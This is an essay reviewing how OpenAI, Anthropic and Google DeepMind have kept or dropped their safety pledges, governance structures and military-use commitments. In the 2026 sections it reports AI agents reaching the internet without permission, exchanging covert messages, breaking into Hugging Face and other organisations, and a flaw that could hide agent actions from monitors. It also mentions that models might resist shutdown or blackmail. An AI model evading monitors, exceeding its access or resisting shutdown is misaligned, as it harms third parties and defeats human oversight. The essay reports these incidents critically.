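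OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from that announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release, in which OpenAI said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website, where the sentence now ends at "possible". The edit works against the company, even though it looks sinister, because the original wording let OpenAI hold back dangerous work and the new wording commits it to sharing everything it can.

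OpenAI has not shared everything it can. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or training, citing both safety and competition. It had warned in 2018 that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but it did not mention competition.

OpenAI stopped being a pure charity in March 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It launched its first commercial product in June 2020.

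OpenAI made the change to raise billions of dollars for computing power, and a charity without that money probably couldn't have built AGI. But OpenAI did have an alternative, because it had also said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build AGI safely.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

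The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the company adopt the Charter's principles as a condition of restructuring. But according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI didn't write the promise into its certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company but left out the promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That might also slow OpenAI down, but it doesn't commit the company to helping a competitor win. Altman promised to explain when, how and why the company's principles change, but he didn't explain this omission.

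The promise may already apply. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, at least one rival very probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, since the top American labs are only months apart. OpenAI could reply that it will get there first, or that no rival is careful enough to deserve its help. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, so it can keep the promise on its website without ever acting on it.

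### The board that dismissed Altman

In 2019 OpenAI told its investors that the mission came before their returns, and gave the non-profit's board control of the company so that it could enforce this. On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to fire Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman. He returned within five days, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

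There is little evidence that this was a defeat for safety, though people often describe it that way. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account partly fits this conclusion. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. However, directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

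The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep him out without the support of the staff and the main investor. The board also barely explained its decision, so nobody knows whether employees would have supported it if it had documented safety reasons for dismissing him.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, which it called "superalignment". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups.

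*Fortune* reported soon afterwards that the team had never received close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Its sources were anonymous, but Leike had publicly said much the same. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he didn't say how much the team had received.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and was spread over four years. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to just 2% of the new total. OpenAI seems to have missed even this target, though it never published the figures needed to confirm that.

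### Shares in return for silence

On the day Leike posted his criticism, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and barred them from mentioning the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he thought refusing would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

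Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. Within a week OpenAI had released former employees from the promise. It said it had never taken anyone's shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

OpenAI corrected this quickly and completely once the public knew. But the agreements had silenced the people who best knew whether the company was keeping its other promises, so the lack of complaints from former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that it was keeping them.

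### Safeguards that depend on a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI could consistently keep both the Charter and the new clause, because the Charter covers a careful rival and the clause covers a careless one. The clause applies an engineer's argument that "someone else would do it" to a whole company. If anybody can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by restricting its own. But a second model without safeguards may still be easier to use or better at the task, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's decision to justify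 weakening its own safeguards.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It largely covers models the company has released, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers those it runs internally. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework also leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this weaker policy, but following the stricter Preparedness Framework remains voluntary.

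### Who controls the company now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the non-profit altogether. The two attorneys general objected, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what they obtained in return for letting a revised plan go ahead. Not For Private Gain compares the old and new structures:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
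|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| The non-profit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years |
| Running the company | The non-profit controls its management | The non-profit appoints the directors |
| Mission against profit | The mission comes first | The mission comes first on safety and security only |
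| AGI, once it exists | The non-profit governs it | No special rule |

Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI stresses that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can replace the company's directors at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

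The Foundation's control is weaker than it looks, because almost the same people sit on both boards. At first Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second. The OpenAI Foundation says it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, and that he is only an observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

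OpenAI once gave a safety reason for capping returns, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed the incentive to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". When Altman announced the end of the caps in May 2025, he said they had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. But more competition doesn't remove the danger that a company will take such risks for profit, and probably increases it. OpenAI also had a financial reason to restructure, since SoftBank had said it would halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't do so by the end of the year.

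### What the Foundation holds and spends

The public may have gained financially from the deal. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion. The non-profit's old 2% would be worth about $17 billion at that price, while its new stake is worth close to $200 billion.

The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. OpenAI hasn't published them, so outsiders can't calculate the real difference. But suppose they had limited everyone except the non-profit to $2 trillion in total, and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion. The non-profit would have received $8 trillion under the old rules, but would get about $2.6 trillion from its 26% stake under the new ones, plus anything from extra shares. The new rules are therefore worse for the public if OpenAI builds the future it describes, but better if AI turns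 out to be an ordinary big business.

The Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation began the year with only about $14 million and didn't receive its new stake until late October.

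In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and it has promised a total of $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In October it announced $50 million for 163 American charities (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These are large sums, but $1 billion is less than 1% of what the Foundation holds. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% a year, though the OpenAI Foundation isn't one. It would have to sell shares to spend much more. Still, if Altman expects AGI within months, a charity meant to help the world prepare has little reason to save its money for later.

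### Mission wording, mission staff and advertising

American charities describe their mission in their tax filings. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI changed its description six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the description in the filing for 2024 is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

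The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement made headlines, but it is weak evidence of drift. The 2018 Charter had stated the mission in nearly the same words as the new version, also without "safely" in that sentence. OpenAI also deleted its old claim that it was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. This made the statement more honest, since the company had been taking investors' money since 2019.

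OpenAI's breakup of the teams responsible for its mission is more telling. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to explain the mission to employees and the public. It disbanded the team in February 2026, reassigned its half-dozen or so members and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson called this routine reorganisation. OpenAI had already broken up Leike's team and another that studied whether the world was ready for AGI, so this was the third such team it had disbanded in 21 months. Safety staff may well influence more products when they work throughout a company, but then nobody in particular has the job of telling its leaders that they are straying from the mission.

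Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned that same month, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that she didn't think advertising was immoral, but she worried that a company earning money from advertisers would be tempted to manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts.

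OpenAI said that advertisements would help pay for free access, that they wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but feared that the company would later override them, because it was building a business with strong incentives to do so. Her resignation doesn't prove this prediction, but Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, less than two years before OpenAI turned to it.

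### What the court decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company for betraying its charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

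OpenAI won the case, but the jury didn't rule on whether it had violated its original non-profit structure, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out. The testimony was more useful than the verdict. It included Kolter's account of the delays, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

### The summer of 2026

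The agents' break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's safety promises more severely than any lawsuit. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's discovery was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They patched the system and restarted the tests, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but didn't run it on those tests.

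OpenAI then gave up development time and computing power for safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

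On 28 August, ten days after that announcement, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 2 September an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, cut off their internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards.

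Two pauses in three months are good evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed for safety, at least after an accident. The company did less well at preparing. Its framework contained no safeguards for models with critical abilities, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. By August it thought its next model, Astra, might already have reached it in cybersecurity, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its precautions. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

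### Openness and audits

OpenAI has recently become more open about its research. In August 2026 it disclosed that its research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. In November it published its training loss, the logarithm of the perplexity that Pachocki wants to limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that this would show competitors where it stood, information of a kind it had withheld when it released GPT-4. Thezvi records that Kokotajlo, who had been ready to lose his shares rather than stay silent, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

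OpenAI's lobbying on audits matters because a company can stop publishing such figures at any time, while a law could compel it to let outsiders check them. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit bills in states including Massachusetts. Bores isn't neutral, because a political fund that Brockman helped finance had campaigned against him. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, answered that the company was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI also backed an audit bill in California. Comparing that bill with the amendments its lobbyists sought in Massachusetts could help show whether the company has changed its mind or just prefers a weaker bill.

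## Anthropic's record against its founding promises

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and then left to start Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's founders say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they also believed they could lead on safety only by building advanced models themselves. Those aims conflict if building advanced models speeds up the AI race.

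### What they said about pushing the frontier

Anthropic made its clearest early statement on capabilities in March 2023, when it wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to study it rather than release it. It began releasing Claude in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already out and the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. Anthropic may have given up a great deal by waiting, since it might otherwise have launched the first famous chatbot.

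Other people remember a broader promise. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety movement, had the impression that Anthropic wouldn't release models significantly more capable than its competitors'. Zarkesh recalls an aim of staying near the frontier without speeding up the field, though he joined only in October 2024. Anthropic promised neither in its written statement, which covers what it publishes and explains one decision about one model, so anyone who relied on the broader promise was relying on conversations and impressions.

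A leaked document is harder for Anthropic to explain than anyone's memory. In April 2023, a month after the statement, TechCrunch described an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. It would have been hard to build such a model without putting any pressure on rivals, though Anthropic could say that they would have caught up by the time it was ready.

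Ellen concedes that none of Anthropic's releases through October 2024 was a major advance on what others had. In July 2023 the company was the first to offer a chatbot that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser, though the agent worked poorly.

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders in AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged its Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, and read the company's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. Anthropic has still held some models back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, it didn't release Mythos widely in spring 2026, but used it with partners to find and fix security weaknesses.

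### The charge that the founders were always accelerators

Ellen thinks the founders never put safety first, and begins the case against them with their time at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, but some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He planned to build a lead and delay the model's release, leaving time to make it safe. But OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 by June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta began asking their managers for the means to build something similar.

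Amodei's colleagues also published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Ellen argues that this showed competitors where to invest. She doubts the usual defence that somebody else would soon have done the same, because Google's executives refused to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT frightened them.

This is good evidence about the years before ChatGPT. It can't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because Anthropic didn't exist yet, but it gave people a reason to doubt the company's later assurances. Amodei had already tried to race ahead first and be careful later, and OpenAI sold the model before he got the chance. The charge is weaker for the years since ChatGPT, when Google, Meta and Chinese companies were spending heavily regardless of what Anthropic did. Ellen also says the critique isn't a balanced analysis,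 and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in what it releases.

One AI safety researcher thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse if its staff had resisted more. But he also thinks its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would push the frontier or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

Both parts of his view could be true, and the second would matter even if the first were true. Suppose a researcher turned down a university post in 2022 to join Anthropic because someone there told her the company would stay behind the frontier. If pushing the frontier made the world safer, she has helped do some good, but through work she didn't agree to. She also has less reason to believe the company's next assurance, which is awkward for a company that justifies competing by saying it is more trustworthy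 than its rivals.

### The 2023 policy and its first revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the industry's safety frameworks, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 would require much stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

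Other companies wrote their own versions of the policy, and GovAI, a research centre, says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the best example of Amodei's "race to the top" working.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the revisions. The main ones are:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests its models at least every six months instead of every three, and redefines the safety levels |
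| March 2025 | It splits the danger threshold for AI that does AI research into two |
| May 2025 | It no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | It states that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and gives its outside trustees a say over external reviews |

In October 2024 Anthropic also listed its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. It then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that rushing makes them worse. That explanation is plausible, and few companies volunteer their lapses. But the normalisation of deviance also begins when an organisation loosens a rule soon after breaking it.

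Anthropic dropped another promise more quietly. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what to look for next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without fully doing this. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But it had also promised to develop tests that would give early warning that a model was approaching those thresholds, and the policy didn't include such tests.

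The same release also showed the policy working. Evaluators had found that Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, so Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards it had promised for such a model.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central promise. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a promise never to train a model unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors continued. The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions.

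The new policy relies mainly on openness. Anthropic publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with detailed goals and "Risk Reports" that estimate the danger from its models. Outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company also promises to match its rivals' safety efforts, and an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists commitments that depend on competitors.

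The newsletter Memorandum says Anthropic would now pause only on a "dual condition", which requires that it be leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe be material. On the face of it, such a pause would last only about as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic paused while three months ahead, a rival would pass it about three months later, and Anthropic could then resume because it would no longer be leading.

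Kaplan's reason is sensible, and Carlsmith gives much the same reason for not wanting Anthropic to shut down by itself. But that reason applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having strong competitors. A promise to stop only when stopping would help is also much harder for outsiders to check, because the company decides what would help. The idea wasn't entirely new either, since the October 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

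The timing is suspicious too. On 10 February Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. So Anthropic dropped the pledge just as the pledge was becoming likely to constrain the company. An innocent explanation is that a rule is bad if nobody can tell when it applies, and the company could discover that problem only by getting close to the threshold.

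The policy has lost a benefit that Christiano praised in 2023, when he was one of Anthropic's trustees. He wrote that policies like this reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if a company couldn't get its protections ready in time. He added that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer.

The rewrite also affects staff. In March Anthropic published a new procedure for employees to report breaches of the policy, with protection against retaliation and a way to ask informally whether something counts as a breach. This is a real improvement, but employees can use it only where the company has promised something definite. Under the old policy, an employee could have reported that the company was training a model without the required safeguards. Under the new one, she may find it harder to report that a model is dangerous than that a document is late.

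In June Anthropic called for a pause that would begin only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public the week before, and some observers suspected the call was hype.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026, two weeks before the policy rewrite. He doesn't mention the policy in his resignation letter, which he reprints in *Why I Left Anthropic*, so the letter isn't evidence that he left in protest at the rewrite. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one. He praised his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions. He was proud of having helped to build and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he hoped to study poetry next.

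Critics quote Sharma's remark about pressure to set aside what matters most. He said he had seen this in himself, in Anthropic and in society at large, which makes it a mild accusation. A more interesting footnote mentions two internal documents he had written on the subject, one of them about strengthening the company's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He says he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent him. Anthropic could let him publish them with any trade secrets removed, so that outsiders could judge whether he had described ordinary office compromises or something worse.

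### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different promise at some risk to itself. It wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. After Anthropic refused to drop its demands, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems.

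Anthropic lost defence work, including a contract worth up to $200 million, and spent much of the year in court. In August a California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, accepting that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

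In hindsight, the refusal doesn't seem to have done Anthropic much harm. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times the figure a year earlier, and refusing the Pentagon may even have attracted some customers and recruits. But its leaders couldn't have known that in February, and they were defying a government with many other ways to hurt them.

This is the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle before money. But it concerns what customers do with finished models, and a company can be strict about that while building more powerful models as fast as it can. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and refused the Pentagon in the same week. Employees who had joined because they feared mass surveillance had good reason to be proud of the company that week, but those worried about losing control of AI had reason for concern.

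### Who can overrule whom

After OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back, Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that Anthropic's top lawyer told them it couldn't.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. The founders therefore set up a trust of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose some of the directors. The trust chose one in five at first and can now elect a majority.

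The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, as a spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But they can remove the directors they elected, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. New directors could then presumably dismiss him.

The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the Trust's directors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they decide by majority how to use it, so four founders can control those votes. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees get their votes almost entirely by pledging shares to charity.

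In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff might be able to help defeat its trustees by voting. This could protect the company if the trust acted foolishly, but it could also shield the founders from a trust that was right, and the voters would own valuable shares. Employees who hold such votes share some responsibility for how the company governs itself, whatever their job.

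Ellen complains that the trustees have mostly chosen directors, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, for their success in growing technology companies. Thezvi similarly thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trustees request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve its choice of reviewers, which should help them get expertise they lack.

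### Gulf money and the stock market

Anthropic has also changed its mind about whose money it will take. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, because he thought giving such governments control of the computers was more dangerous than giving them a share of the profits. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

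Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and he was frank with his staff, but this is a fairly clear case of Anthropic relaxing a principle because it needed money. By June 2026 it had little need for more, since it had raised $141 billion in total and still held about $131 billion, according to thezvi.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, WGCU reports, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

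The prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and that Anthropic can't be sure of preventing them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people. Companies routinely list everything that could go wrong, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice to avoid a disaster.

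Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the public's benefit. But thezvi also found that the company didn't intend to slow down alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's contracts may matter more than its stated purpose. It has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252 billion over the coming years for computing power, whether or not the company uses it. Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times since 2023 and can do so again without anyone's permission, but it can't change those contracts by itself. During a pause, it could still use the computers for safety research or to run existing models, but a long pause would be far more expensive now than when it first promised one.

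### Outside evaluators and a delayed model

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. It had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei later partly blamed faulty training exercises that the company had failed to filter out.

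According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators desks, passes, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators could talk to staff and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae calls this a serious measure but points out that it lets other people check Anthropic without slowing the company down.

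Anthropic did slow down in November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. A hundred people were about 2% of its staff, but presumably a much larger share of those who can build a frontier model.

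Six weeks is a substantial delay in so close a race. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it doesn't always. The delay counts strongly in Anthropic's favour because no rival had to agree to it first and the February policy doesn't seem to have required it. That also left Anthropic's leaders free to choose how long it would last, and they can decide against another one. The 2023 pledge was supposed to settle such questions before Anthropic had a model ready to release and money to lose by waiting.

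## Google DeepMind and the promise not to build weapons

Anthropic's leaders could refuse the Pentagon's terms because they control their own company. DeepMind's founders gave up that kind of control when they sold their lab to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models, on classified networks.

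Google abandoned the promise in stages. Over twelve years it published or signed several texts about military AI, and the later ones ruled out much less than the first.

### From no military use to any lawful use

Neither side has published the 2014 contract, so outsiders know its terms only from descriptions. If those descriptions are accurate, the contract barred Google from using DeepMind's technology to help an army, even with paperwork. But no outsider could enforce the promise, and Google now owned the company it had made the promise to. DeepMind's founders wanted firmer protection and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, and the talks ended in 2021.

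The promise became much harder to keep in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab. Gemini was now both DeepMind's technology and Google's most important AI product, so Google couldn't keep DeepMind's technology from militaries without refusing to sell them Gemini. Perrigo reports that by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

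Google had also made a narrower promise that covered the whole company's AI. It published its AI Principles in June 2018, after staff protests led it to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage (Fortune, 2026). Under the heading "applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violates international norms. But it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, which the 2014 promise had apparently ruled out for DeepMind's technology.

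In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with these principles.

DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, also signed a public pledge in 2018. They promised not to take part in or "support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The word "support" makes the pledge broad, because a company can support a weapon without building it. But the pledge covers only one kind of weapon, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep it.

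In February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden applications, as Zeff reported in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (2025). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. The new principles require the likely benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. They mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but they don't name anything that Google will refuse to build. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already removed restrictions on military work in 2024, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

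### What the Pentagon agreed to

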